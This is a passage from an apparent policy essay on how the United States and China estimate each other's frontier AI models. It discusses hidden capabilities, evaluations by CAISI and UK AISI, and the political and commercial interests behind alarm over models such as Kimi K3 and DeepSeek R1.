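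Secrecy about constraints matters as much as secrecy about progress, because a rival whose companies hide chip shortages and failed training runs may be weaker than it looks. The bank's account is therefore a reason to widen the range of estimates in both directions, though R1 is an example only of a rival being stronger than it looked.

### How China sees American models

Beijing has more reason than Washington to assume the worst about its rival's models, because American testers can download the leading Chinese models while Chinese testers can't download Claude or GPT. Anthropic at first withheld Mythos even from most American users. Chinese official estimates of American models are also much harder to find than American estimates of Chinese ones, so there is less public evidence about Beijing, where the prediction would be most likely to hold.

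JPMorganChase reports that some people in China, whom it doesn't identify, called Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek", presumably meaning that an American release had now shocked China as R1 had shocked the United States. The phrase suggests that they were surprised by a large American advance, but it doesn't show whether they thought the advance had a limit.

Chinese developers and newspapers have made more definite comparisons. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that Moonshot said Kimi K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. In the state-run *China Daily*, Cheng (2026), in *Report affirms China's AI rise*, read Stanford University's AI Index as a sign that a long-assumed American lead was ending. That reading rested on a figure, quoted by Futurism, showing the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. Percentages can make a gap look small, and CAISI's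 tests in April put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. If anything, the newspaper underrated the rival, which suits a government that wants to show its policy is working.

Some Chinese worries about American AI don't depend on how capable it is. Remler cites Chinese military commentators who argued in 2023 that Western models reflect Western political values and could subtly influence users' behaviour, which even a weak model could do. Brookings Institution researcher Chan (2026) testified to Congress that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves many industries and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If he is right, an American lead at the frontier may alarm Beijing less than a Chinese lead would alarm Washington, though Mythos's skill at finding software flaws would worry any government.

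The journal *Wenhua Zongheng*, in its introduction to the Chinese translation of the CNAS report, dismisses American claims of "security threats" as a way to lobby the US government into suppressing China. It says American hawks are reacting to a challenge to their country's technological dominance. The translators give no evidence about CNAS's motives, and they have a national interest of their own. But they are right that claims about a rival's strength can serve a political purpose.

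### Fear, ignorance and interest

The alarm over Chinese models could have several causes, and each would respond to different evidence.

| Reason for alarm | What should reduce it |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows how much a released model can still improve | New tests of the same weights with better methods |
| The rival may be hiding a stronger model | Intelligence about its internal models, or access to them |
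| The alarm helps a policy or a business | A change in the speaker's interests |
| Released models can already do serious harm | Better defences |

Only the first reason is the one that the argument about ceilings depends on. The last needs no worst-case assumption at all.

Political interest is the easiest to recognise, as in several reactions to Kimi K3. Constantin's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (2026) reported that on 17 July Sacks said K3 showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned against American regulation. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. About a week later, The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) quoted Sacks as saying that the "Kimi Panic" had to stop and that America would keep winning if it avoided unnecessary rules. The official test results came out that same week and may have reassured him, but he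 drew the same conclusion about regulation both times.

Businesses have interests on both sides. Semafor cites a columnist who called Chinese progress a "gift" to American AI companies because it strengthens their case against regulation. 179 startups and founders who want cheap models asked the government in a letter not to ban Chinese open-weight models. Thorbecke reports in *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* that Nvidia's chief executive promoted a second letter, in defence of open models, and that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run such models. Anthropic, whose closed models compete with open ones, signed neither letter. These interests are a good reason to trust test results over public statements about them, though they don't make anyone's estimate wrong.

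The measures that American officials threatened that month also had little to do with how much K3 might still improve. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talked of sanctions over stolen technology, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that Moonshot had evaded controls on Nvidia chips.

A few commentators have explicitly raised the fear of hidden models. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, told Axios that the Chinese may well "have things privately that are really, really good". Axios described much of the debate as being about the risk of a surprise tomorrow. At the height of the excitement over K3, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, and quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of AEI as saying that nobody "truly knows what's going on". The next day, UK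 AISI and CAISI reported that K3 was well behind the best American models at cyber tasks. Their test could correct impressions of K3, but it could not settle suspicions about models that nobody outside China has seen.

Official testing might have reduced some of these doubts, but CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. According to Khanna, the administration removed one in April after four days, and his successor resigned in July after three months. Khanna also cites reports that CAISI was blocked from publishing assessments. The government may have neglected CAISI because it thought tests were useless, but it may also have been complacent, short of staff or unhappy with the results.

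Uncertainty about how far a released model can improve is the hardest of these motives to find in public statements, but it may still contribute to the fear of hidden models. JPMorganChase treats R1 as hidden progress that suddenly became visible, and Qian thinks many Americans are still affected by that shock. Yet DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base model of V3, which it had released a month earlier. An official who cites R1 as a reason to expect the worst could be afraid of what China is hiding, or of how much it can still improve a model that others have already tested.
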